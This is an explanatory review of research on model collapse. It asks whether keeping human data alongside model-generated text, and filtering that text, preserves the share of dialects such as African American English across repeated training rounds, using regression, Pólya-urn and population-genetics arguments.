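# Accumulating versus replacing human data as a brake on dialect erosion

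## Dialect text, filters and repeated training on model output

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text. Almost all of that text once came from people. A growing share now comes from earlier language models, because developers generate training text on purpose and also collect it from the web, where many pages are machine-written. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, cite an estimate that roughly 30% of the internet was generated content as of 2025.

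Before training a model, developers usually run the text through filters that discard documents scoring badly for quality, language or toxicity. Deas, Vente and colleagues found in *Data Caricatures* (2025) that most such filters keep mainstream English more readily than dialect writing. The share of dialect text can therefore shrink each time a model's output is filtered and used to train the next model, and dialect erosion is the cumulative loss over many rounds.

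To limit the general harm from training on model output, researchers have proposed adding machine text to the original human text instead of replacing it. They have mainly tested whether this keeps error from rising. Whether it also preserves dialects is largely an open question.

### A dialect and its share of the text

African American English is a convenient example because researchers have measured so much about it. African Americans across the United States are its main speakers, though not its only ones, and linguists also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language. Since William Labov's work in 1972, linguists have treated it as a rule-governed system, not as faulty standard English. In "He be doing too much", an example from *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026), the uninflected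 "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that he is always doing too much. "I done lost my wallet" corresponds to the standard "I have lost my wallet".

The standard variety is the prestige form of a language, and most filters are built to recognise it as good text. Arabic has a standard variety, as English does. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, describes the same hierarchy between Modern Standard Arabic and the regional dialects, and uses the term "prestige drift" to describe how standard forms gradually replace dialect ones as text is repeatedly processed.

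The dialect share, p, is the fraction of documents in a training set, or in a model's output, that are in a given non-standard variety. Its starting value is p0. If 100 documents in a corpus of 1,000 are in dialect, p0 is 10%, a figure chosen here only for easy arithmetic. Deas and colleagues examined twelve open training corpora, plus a strictly educational one as a baseline, and found that African American Language made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents. These numbers may be too high, since an automatic classifier produced them. When native speakers checked a sample of the texts it had flagged in one corpus, they found identifiable dialect features in fewer than half.

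If dialect text's share falls, the most direct effect on speakers would be that models write their variety less. Models already write it less than people do. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave three model configurations 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers and asked for the next turn, without mentioning dialect. Between 5.0% and 7.5% of the generated turns contained at least one of five dialect features, compared with 14% of the speakers' actual turns, though the comparison rests on only 100 human turns.

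Asking a model to write in the dialect does not fix this. Dunlap and McCoy did so, and report that Meta's Llama used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people do. In their imitation interviews, Google's Gemma used "ain't" about three times as often as the human speakers, while GPT-4o-mini hardly used it at all. A document can therefore count towards the dialect share even if it represents the dialect inaccurately.

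Models may also understand the dialect less well. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models the same 1,200 reasoning problems in standard and African American English. All eight scored lower overall on the dialect version. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, scored 91.1% on the standard version and 88.0% on the dialect version. The study's nine base models (models before any training as assistants) also predicted the dialect text less accurately per word. Scarcity of the dialect in training data is a plausible explanation, but Yang trained no models and so could not test it. It is unknown how much a given drop in the dialect's share of training data would reduce comprehension.

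Some dialect speakers would not mind if models stopped producing dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably the more dialect features the chatbots produced. A model can understand a dialect without imitating it, but it presumably needs dialect text in its training data to understand it. Dialect's share of the training data is therefore more important than its share of the output.

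### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle of training a model, generating text with it, filtering that text and building the next training set. With the example corpus it goes like this:

1. A developer trains a model on the 1,000 human documents, 100 of them in dialect.
2. The model generates 1,000 new documents. Suppose it reproduces the mix it was trained on, so that 100 of these are in dialect too. (Given the measurements above, this is generous.)
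3. A filter keeps 80% of the standard documents and 60% of the dialect ones. These pass rates are invented for the example. They leave 720 standard documents and 60 dialect documents.
4. The developer builds the next training set from the 780 survivors, with or without the older text.

Among the survivors the dialect share is 60/780, or 7.7%. What happens next depends on the fourth step. Under replacement, each round trains only on text generated by the previous round's model. Under accumulation, each round trains on everything so far: the original human data plus all the synthetic (model-generated) data added since. With H for the human text and S1, S2 and so on for each round's filtered output, the two schemes look like this:

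```
REPLACEMENT
  train on H              ->  generate, filter  ->  S1
  train on S1             ->  generate, filter  ->  S2
  train on S2             ->  generate, filter  ->  S3

ACCUMULATION
  train on H              ->  generate, filter  ->  S1
  train on H + S1         ->  generate, filter  ->  S2
  train on H + S1 + S2    ->  generate, filter  ->  S3
```

The contrast between replacing and accumulating data comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), which does not include a filter. In the example, replacement gives the second model a training set that is 7.7% dialect. Accumulation gives it a growing pool of text, with 160 dialect documents out of 1,780, or 9.0%. Keeping the human text makes the first drop in dialect smaller, but that text will be a smaller part of the pool in every later round, and one round does not show where the dialect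 share ends up. In an intermediate scheme, subsampled accumulation, the pool keeps everything but each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of it.

### What "model collapse" means

Concern about training on model output comes largely from experiments that replace human data with it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the training data of their successors. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content, the tails of the distribution. By late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

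In their language experiment, they took OPT-125m, a small Meta model already trained on general text, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training set, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset the size of the original. Each later model trained on the dataset generated by the one before it. They measured perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to about 28. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a passable if muddled paragraph on architecture, but by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

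A second version added a random 10% of the original data back at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison is not quite clean. But newer experiments had similar results. A simple word-sequence model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) lost four in five of its rare words over twelve generations of training on its own samples, and any fraction of fresh human text stopped the decline. A small generative network in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) went from thirty distinct clusters of data to one within fifteen generations, while including about 10% real data preserved all thirty.

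Larger models also degrade when they train only on their own output, but not always steadily. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own unfiltered output for ten generations, in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, the degree to which expressions are built from reusable parts in regular ways, first rose and then fell.

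"Collapse" covers quite different outcomes in this literature. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight meanings:

- a rapid and severe rise in average error on real data;
- any rise in that error at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- error that grows without limit as the rounds go on;
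- variance shrinking towards zero, so that outputs become nearly identical;
- a change in the scaling law, the regular relation between the amount of training data and performance;
- whole clusters of the real data disappearing or blurring into one another;
- rare content disappearing;
- content appearing that has no counterpart in the real data.

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with an image generator, the standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged from the same graph that collapse had been avoided because error had stopped rising. Even the OPT-125m result can depend on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the paper the error rose, fell back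 and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. On their reading, that counts as collapse only because later models produced text the first model would never have produced.

When a dialect dwindles, rare content disappears or, if the dialect starts out as common as in the 10% example, a whole cluster does. The reassuring results about accumulation concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no work connecting the other kinds of collapse to how data carries over from round to round. They predict that average error will not grow uncontrollably under realistic conditions but that some rare content will be lost, and they decline to guess how much or how quickly.

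### Loss by chance and loss by rejection

Rare content can vanish from a training loop for two reasons, which Riis (2026) distinguishes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* using terms from population genetics.

Drift is loss by chance. A model's output is a finite sample, and a sample never matches its source exactly. If M documents are drawn independently from a source with dialect share p, the expected share in the sample is still p. The actual share scatters around it with a standard deviation of

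√( p(1 − p) / M ),

and the probability that the sample contains no dialect at all is (1 − p)^M. For the 1,000-document example the typical scatter is about 0.95 percentage points, up as often as down, and the chance of losing every dialect document at once is negligible. Individual words are in more danger. A word that makes up one in a thousand of the words in the source has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If each round trains only on the last round's output, and the model gives no probability to words it has not seen, that word is gone for good.

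Drift is weaker when there is more text. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that at the scale of all public text, complete collapse by chance alone would take trillions of successive models, though rare items would disappear much sooner.

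Selection is systematic loss, in which some step in the training loop lets one kind of text through more often than another. Riis finds that its effect depends on what the filter selects for. A filter that checks whether code passes its tests can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would lose. Riis warns that filtering open-ended prose may instead reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Jarvis and colleagues also list biased automatic curation among the ways collapse could disproportionately harm communities with little text online, but their position paper includes no experiment on this.

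The effect of selection does not weaken as the corpus grows. With a million documents in the example, the random scatter shrinks to 0.03 percentage points, but the filter still cuts the dialect share from 10% to 7.7%, a drop about 77 times the scatter. Any tendency of the model itself to write less dialect than it was trained on also persists as the corpus grows. The OPT-125m experiment had a bias of this kind built in, because its models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so favours common wording before any filter is applied.

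Keeping the human data is an obvious remedy for drift, since a word that one sample happens to miss is still in the original text for the next model. It is much less clear whether this also counters selection. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the pool unfiltered, and error on real text stayed bounded. Suppose instead that every round's output first goes through a filter that accepts a smaller fraction of dialect text than of standard text. Does the dialect share of the pool, which starts at p0, settle above zero or keep falling towards zero? If it keeps falling, how much slower is the fall than under replacement?

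## Why keeping the human data bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used experiments and a short proof to argue that accumulation avoids model collapse. They consider collapse avoided as long as error on real data stays bounded, even if it rises somewhat.

### Small models trained on children's stories

Their main experiment used four small language models: a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and three versions of Llama 2 with 12, 42 and 125 million. The researchers trained each model from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. They chose it because very small models can learn to write coherent stories from it, which made it practical to train one model after another. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data came from machines. It served as the human data because it stayed fixed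 and the researchers measured every later model against it.

The researchers trained the first model on TinyStories for one pass. They then sampled a new dataset of the same size from each model and either replaced the earlier text with it or added it to the earlier text. Every model started from new random parameters, so only text carried over between rounds. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy loss on the original kind of story. This loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of about 0.7 doubles the perplexity.

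| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacement raised the loss in every row, and accumulation lowered it slightly. The researchers continued some of the replacement runs to a tenth model, where the GPT-2 loss reached 2.91. By the eighth round, the largest Llama under replacement wrote non-words such as "possibilitant" and "lovedk". Under accumulation, the third-round version of that Llama still wrote a coherent story about a crab and a shell.

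The second row of the table is the most relevant to dialects. Temperature sets how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At 1.0 the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged, and at 0.3 it picks common continuations much more often than it would at 1.0. Low temperature therefore skews the text towards common continuations in every round, a little as a biased filter would. Under replacement, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model, a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with about 6 for the first model. Under accumulation, the fourth model did almost as well at 0.3 as at 1.0.

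That is encouraging, but the reported losses for accumulation stop at the fourth model, when the original stories still made up a quarter of the training text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a pool in which the original is one part in fifty. It also measured only average loss.

Accumulation lowered the loss partly because it gave the fourth GPT-2 four times as much text to train on and more training steps. To separate the effect of volume from that of keeping old data, the researchers ran a control that discarded the old data but generated enough new text to match the size of the accumulated pool. The fourth model then had a loss of 2.18, compared with 2.39 under plain replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Volume therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, and keeping the older text accounts for the rest. The researchers also gave the first model more or less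 training, in case a poor first batch of synthetic text had caused the damage, and saw no qualitative difference.

### Molecules and faces

The researchers repeated the comparison on two other kinds of data, including the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. They trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model (a model that generates data by gradually removing noise), on 40,000 shapes and ran eight rounds. The loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation, but under replacement it jumped with the first model trained on synthetic shapes and barely worsened after that.

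The other was CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces. Here the researchers used variational autoencoders, models that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. These models generate new faces from random codes. The researchers added 163,000 generated faces per round. Under replacement, the models ended up producing essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the faces became less varied. They still differed in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include minor details such as glasses and accessories.

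When the researchers gave the models real photographs to compress and rebuild, the models could still reproduce the glasses and hats. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that such details had come to occupy a smaller region of the code space, so random codes landed there less often. Similarly, a language model could still understand a dialect but hardly ever write it. The dialect would then be rare in the next round's synthetic data, which consists only of what the model writes.

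Image models have also deteriorated quickly even when the old data stayed in the training set, according to work by Martínez and colleagues that Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite. This seems to have happened only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the training set already contained.

### The regression argument, step by step

To explain these results, Gerstgrasser and colleagues turned to linear regression, which predicts a number from several input features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. Suppose the true weights are w*, there are d features, and every observed outcome includes random noise with variance σ². The first model fits its weights to T real data points. It gets

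w₁ = w* + e₁,

where e₁ is an error caused by the noise. On average e₁ is zero. If the features are independent and on the same scale, its expected squared size is

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

With 10 features, 1,011 data points and σ² = 1, V is 0.01.

The first model now generates synthetic outcomes for the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same strength. Fitting weights to this new batch alone gives w₁ + e₂. These weights keep the first model's error, because that model generated the batch, and add a new independent error, e₂, of the same expected size.

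Under replacement this repeats, and after n rounds the weights are w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up to a total error of nV. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had proved this before the accumulation paper appeared.

Under accumulation the model fits all n batches together. They are equally large and share the same inputs, so the result is the plain average of what the separate batches would give. The first n − 1 batches average to wₙ₋₁, the previous model's weights. The new batch on its own gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, and it makes up 1/n of the pool. So

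wₙ = ((n − 1)/n) · wₙ₋₁ + (1/n) · (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Each new error enters at 1/n of its size, and its square at 1/n². The expected error after n rounds is

V · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. With accumulation, the error therefore never exceeds 1.645 times what it was after training on the real data alone.

In the control with equally large but purely synthetic data, the i-th model trains on i × T points, all from the model just before it. The larger sample makes the copying more exact, so the new error has an expected square of V/i, but it is added to the whole previous error. The total expected squared error is V · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like the logarithm of n and has no upper limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues credit Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe with pointing this out to them.

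In units of the first-round error V, the three schemes compare like this:

| Rounds | Replacement | Purely synthetic, growing | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

In the formula wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n, the error stays bounded because the steps away from the starting point get smaller as each new batch becomes a smaller part of a growing pool. The steps also point in random directions, so they partly cancel. The π²/6 bound requires both conditions. Nothing in the formula pulls the model back toward the original data. Once an error is in the model, later batches reproduce it, and the real data is too small a part of the pool to correct it.

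### The same constant in other models

A regression with tidy features is much simpler than a language model, so the result may not fully carry over. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tests accumulation in three settings where Shumailov and colleagues had found collapse under replacement.

In the simplest one, each round estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from data and then draws n new values from the estimated curve. Under replacement the variance shrinks to zero and the mean wanders off. Under accumulation the mean moves just as the regression weights do, by a random error divided by the round number. The variance shrinks slightly in each round, because a finite sample is on average a little less spread out around its own mean than its source is. Kazdan and colleagues showed that round t multiplies the expected variance by

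1 − 1/(n·t²).

The product of all these factors, over infinitely many rounds, is a formula Euler found:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

For n = 100 this is 0.984, so the variance settles at about 98% of its original value. It settles at about 84% with 10 values per round and at 99.8% with 1,000. For large n the formula is close to 1 − π²/(6n), which contains the same constant as the regression result. The expected squared error of the mean also levels off, rising from 1% of the variance to 1.64% when n = 100.

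This calculation assumes that every round adds the same number of values. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop that assumption and allow any number of dimensions. They prove that the expected loss of variance never exceeds 2/n of the original variance, where n is now the size of the first, real sample. They also prove that the estimates recover the true values if fresh real data keeps arriving fast enough.

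Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a much larger class of statistical models. The class covers the exponential family, which includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, and estimators that minimise a loss, such as logistic regression. The last layer of a language model, which turns internal features into probabilities for the next token, is a form of logistic regression with many categories. They express the result as efficiency, the share of the original real data that would train an equally accurate model. Under accumulation, efficiency stays at 60% or more in every later round, while under replacement it falls to 1/G after G rounds, or 1% after a hundred.

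The proof has limits that matter for language models. It is exact only as the number of data points per round becomes very large, and it assumes that the real data follows the kind of model being fitted. It also assumes fixed features, whereas a language model learns its own. Dey and Donoho's tests suggest the pattern holds even when some of these conditions are not met. They ran fifty rounds of logistic regression on four small medical and passenger datasets and found the loss barely rose under accumulation compared with replacement. When they classified images using features from large pretrained networks, the loss rose under both schemes, but more slowly under accumulation. They note that this test does not follow the theory exactly because they had to stop the fitting early.

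The second setting Kazdan and colleagues tried, kernel density estimation, fits the theory less well. This method draws a smooth curve through data by summing small bumps, one centered on each point. To sample from the curve, one picks a data point at random and shifts it by a random distance, typically about the width of the bump, h. Each batch is therefore a slightly blurred copy of the pool, with a wider spread. Under accumulation, the batch added in round t is 1/t of the pool, so it raises the pool's variance by h²/t. The total increase is h² · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit.

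Kazdan and colleagues prove that with a fixed bump width the error eventually diverges, even though all the old data is still there. It diverges extremely slowly, with the variance growing by 5.2h² after 100 rounds and by 9.8h² after 10,000. Accumulation therefore slows the damage but does not bound it when the distortion goes in the same direction and keeps its strength in every round. If the bumps get narrower as the data grows, which is normal statistical practice, the total increase in variance is finite again. In their simulations on four toy datasets, the loss stayed fairly steady for a hundred rounds and in some cases fell, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones.

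In the third setting, language models, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of instructions and responses. Over ten rounds, the loss climbed with replacement but stayed under control with accumulation. These models are up to 3,000 times larger than the smallest one trained on TinyStories, but they had already been trained on a vast amount of other text, and the loop affected only the fine-tuning.

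### Training on a sample of the pool

Under full accumulation, each model trains on the whole pool, so training takes more compute every round as the pool grows. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tested subsampled accumulation, which keeps each model's training set at a fixed size. They compared it with the other two schemes in five settings: the three above, linear regression, and pretraining on TinyStories.

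Loss on real data rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement. In most cases it levelled off, though at a higher value than under full accumulation. Neither Kazdan and colleagues nor Dey and Donoho prove that it must level off. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of a hundred rounds each for one simple estimator and report that the curve seems to stabilise, though they could not tell whether it was still rising very slowly.

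For the mean of a bell curve, we can calculate the error by hand. A model trained on a sample has an extra error because its sample differs by chance from the pool. But the pool stays intact, and this error affects it only through the one batch the model writes, which is a small part of the total. In round i, the pool's average therefore still moves by a random step, with an expected square of at most 2V/i² instead of V/i². Together, the steps and the last model's own sampling error add up to at most about 2.9V, compared with 1.64V for the full pool, so the error levels off, at least in this case.

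A random draw gives every document in the pool the same chance of selection, so the sample has on average the same composition as the pool. This may not hold if a developer instead picks the "best" documents each time.

### The dispute over "strong model collapse"

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that mixing real and synthetic data does not generally prevent collapse, and that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause it.

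Their argument also uses linear regression, but with a single training set instead of a series of rounds. A fraction s of the n data points comes from a synthetic source whose weights are wrong. A model fitted to the mixture ends up between the true weights and the wrong ones, and misses the truth by s times the gap. If c² is the squared gap between the two sources, the test error is approximately

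σ²d/n + s²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If s stays fixed while the training set grows, the error levels off at s²c², which Dohmatob and colleagues call strong model collapse. Giving the real data extra weight does not solve the problem. They show that the best weight for the synthetic data tends to zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding it.

The warning about 1% synthetic data is correct, but the effect is smaller than it sounds. With s = 0.01, the error plateaus at c²/10,000, compared with c²/4 when half the data is synthetic. If c² and σ² are both 1, the error from 1% contamination equals ordinary sampling error only when there are 10,000 data points per feature. The researchers also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement, but the experiment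 did not clearly show the plateau they expected to follow.

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation papers, reply that error does not diverge when data accumulates, even though the human share of the pool shrinks towards zero. They concede that accumulation in the regression still meets two of their eight definitions of collapse: any rise in error, and a change in the scaling law.

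The two results are compatible because they compare the error with different things. After ten rounds in the accumulation table, the error is 1.55V, only moderately worse than at the start. If all ten batches had been real, it would have been about 0.1V, some fifteen times lower. In this model, the nine rounds of synthetic data add no information about w* beyond what the first real batch provided. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare the error with its starting value and find that it stays bounded. Dohmatob and colleagues compare it with what the same amount of real data would have achieved, and by that measure the shortfall keeps growing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) can therefore repeat both claims without contradiction, that accumulation mitigates collapse and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce it.

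Experiments give some support to both sides. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones improved the model. With more than that, adding synthetic examples almost always made it worse. Both the amount and the proportion of real data had a statistically significant effect on the loss. For pretraining, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of mixing at larger scale. Text that a model had rephrased from natural documents did no visible damage when mixed with natural text. Textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when most of the mixture was natural. This fits the formula if rephrased text has a smaller c², as one would expect of text that stays close to a human original.

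### The assumption that synthetic text enters unfiltered

In the accumulation experiments and proofs, everything the model generates in a round goes into the pool unfiltered, which matters a great deal for dialects. This is why the new batch in the regression centres on the current model's weights and the new error averages zero, and why the mean in the bell-curve calculation is as likely to move up as down. A filter that selects items by content moves the centre of the batch, and if it applies the same criteria every round, it moves the centre in the same direction each time.

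Dey and Donoho's theorem allows a developer to give data points different weights, or discard them with a weight of zero, but it explicitly requires each point's weight to be independent of the point itself. The theorem therefore covers random sampling but not quality filters, which discard documents because of their wording.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering of generated data among the questions for future work. They call their setting "maximally pessimistic" because it assumes a future in which synthetic text floods the internet and goes straight into training. Kazdan and colleagues also describe their experiments as pessimistic, because the experiments ignore data quality, whereas engineers in practice filter heavily. On this view, filtering can only improve on what the theorems guarantee.

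That is a reasonable expectation for average error, since removing garbled text from the pool should help. But the filter also removes dialect text, so unfiltered accumulation may be the optimistic case for a dialect.

Other theoretical work supports caution about any step that is consistently biased in one direction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk and finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse, so the amount of data per round has to grow faster to prevent it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study a different kind of selection, in which a statistical procedure picks the variables that look relevant and then fits a model to only those. They note that the stability Gerstgrasser and colleagues found for the fitted model does not automatically extend to a pipeline with such a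 step. Accumulation can still work there if the relevant variables continue to rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data, but if the ranking has reversed, a larger pool makes the wrong ranking more certain.

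## Why a bounded error does not guarantee a stable dialect share

The bounds on accumulation apply to a model's average error on real data, and a dialect's share can change a lot without raising that average much. Halving the share, for example, hardly changes test loss. Accumulation limits how far chance can shift a share, but it does not restore the share. Both problems arise even without a filter, so the simplest starting point is a loop in which everything a model generates goes into the next training set.

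### Under replacement, one variety eventually disappears

In the corpus of 1,000 documents, 100 are in dialect. If each model reproduces the mix it was trained on, every document the first model writes has a 10% chance of being in dialect. Its batch of 1,000 might contain 93 dialect documents. The second model trains only on that batch, so it writes dialect 9.3% of the time, and the number of dialect documents in its own batch will vary around 93 instead of 100. The share keeps changing randomly from round to round until it reaches 0% or 100%, and then it stays there because a model trained on only one variety writes only that variety.

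This is drift, for which the standard model in population genetics is the Wright-Fisher process. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies that model to words in a training loop.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculated how fast the mixture disappears. They studied which token follows a given context, but the same mathematics applies to which variety a document is in. Let S be the chance that two documents picked at random from a batch are in the same variety. At a 10% dialect share, S is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so the chance that they are in different varieties is 0.18.

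Now pick two documents from the next batch of n. With probability 1/n you pick the same document twice, and it matches itself. Otherwise you have two separate draws from the previous model, which match as often as two documents from its training set did. On average, therefore,

Sₘ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · Sₘ₋₁,

and after m rounds

1 − Sₘ = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ · (1 − S₀).

With 1,000 documents per round, the chance that two documents differ in dialect falls from 0.18 to 0.163 after 100 rounds. At that rate it halves about every 693 rounds, compared with every 69 rounds when there are only 100 documents per round.

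Seddik and colleagues also proved that the probability of a variety taking over completely equals its starting share. In the example, the dialect starts at 10%, so it takes over in 10% of runs and disappears in the other 90%. This happens even though the process is unbiased, meaning that the average share across all runs stays at exactly 10% in every round.

This takes a long time in a large corpus. The standard approximation from population genetics gives about 650 rounds for the 1,000-document example, and the time grows in proportion to the number of documents. But Seddik and colleagues note that a corpus usually contains few examples of any one context, so a model's choices in that context can collapse much sooner. For the construction "he be", for example, a training set may contain only a few dozen sentences that show what comes next.

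In simulations with only ten samples per round, Seddik and colleagues found that training each model on the output of the most recent few models delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When they instead drew the ten samples at random from the human data and all past models, only one run in a hundred collapsed within 500 rounds.

### Under accumulation, the share settles at a random level

With no filter, accumulation behaves like a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. An urn contains balls of two colours. You draw one at random, put it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeat indefinitely. In a training loop, the balls are documents, the colours are varieties, and each draw is a model writing one more document for the pool.

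The smallest case starts with one black ball and one red. The chance of drawing black twice is 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of drawing red twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Pal and Mesikepp (2025) show in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* that after any number of draws, every possible number of black balls is equally likely. In their simulations, the proportion of black balls barely changed after the first hundred or so draws, but it settled at a different value in every run.

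Rácz and Bubeck (2016), in *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis*, explain why. Suppose the urn holds N balls and a fraction x of them are black. The next draw adds a black ball with probability x, so the expected number of black balls rises from Nx to Nx + x. Dividing by the new total of N + 1 gives x again, which means that the expected proportion never changes. The actual proportion does move, and the expected square of its next step is

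x(1 − x) / (N + 1)².

Because N keeps growing, the steps shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, and the proportion converges. The limit is random. It follows a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. For a starting share p0 among N balls, the standard deviation of the limit is

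√( p0(1 − p0) / (N + 1) ).

| Starting urn | Typical distance of the final share from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 dialect document in 10 | 9.0 points |
| 10 in 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 in 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 100,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 points |

A real loop adds documents in large batches instead of retraining after each one, which makes the spread a little smaller because documents within a batch do not influence each other. If every batch is as large as the human corpus of 1,000 documents, the typical distance is 0.76 points instead of 0.95. As a rule of thumb, if the original corpus contains a small minority of D dialect documents, chance alone eventually moves their share by about 0.8/√D of its own size. That is 8% for a hundred dialect documents and 80% for one.

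So accumulation protects a dialect from chance quite well if the original corpus contains a reasonable number of dialect documents. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) proves that the expected squared error in the shares, summed over all categories, never exceeds about 1.645/n when each batch contains n documents. The constant is π²/6, as in the regression argument, and the proof likewise needs the synthetic documents to be fair draws from the current model's estimate.

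However, nothing pulls the share back to its starting value. If the dialect makes up 9% of the pool after five rounds, the best forecast for round 500 is 9%, whatever p0 was. Pal and Mesikepp contrast this with the Ehrenfest urn, in which you repeatedly pick a ball at random from all those in two urns and move it to the other urn. The fuller urn is more likely to lose a ball, so the system keeps returning towards balance. Accumulation has no such mechanism, even though every human document stays in the pool.

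### Small biases can decide where the share ends up

A process without a restoring force is sensitive to any consistent push. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the example of Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds many balls of the drawn colour and a few of the other colour, say 1,000 and 1. The proportion always converges to one half, regardless of the starting mix, even though the rule is almost the same as that of Pólya's urn. Majority balls are drawn more often, so the single balls of the undrawn colour more often go to the minority. Given enough draws, this slight push outweighs both chance and the starting mix.

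In a training loop, sampling temperature can push in the opposite direction. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, describe accumulation with an equation very close to the urn's:

new share = old share + (1/(k + 1)) · (generated share − old share + noise),

where k is the number of documents already in the pool. At temperature 1 the generated share equals the old share on average, and only the noise remains. The share then drifts a limited distance, which is smaller for a larger starting corpus. Marchi and colleagues compare this to a marginally stable system in engineering, one that an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilise.

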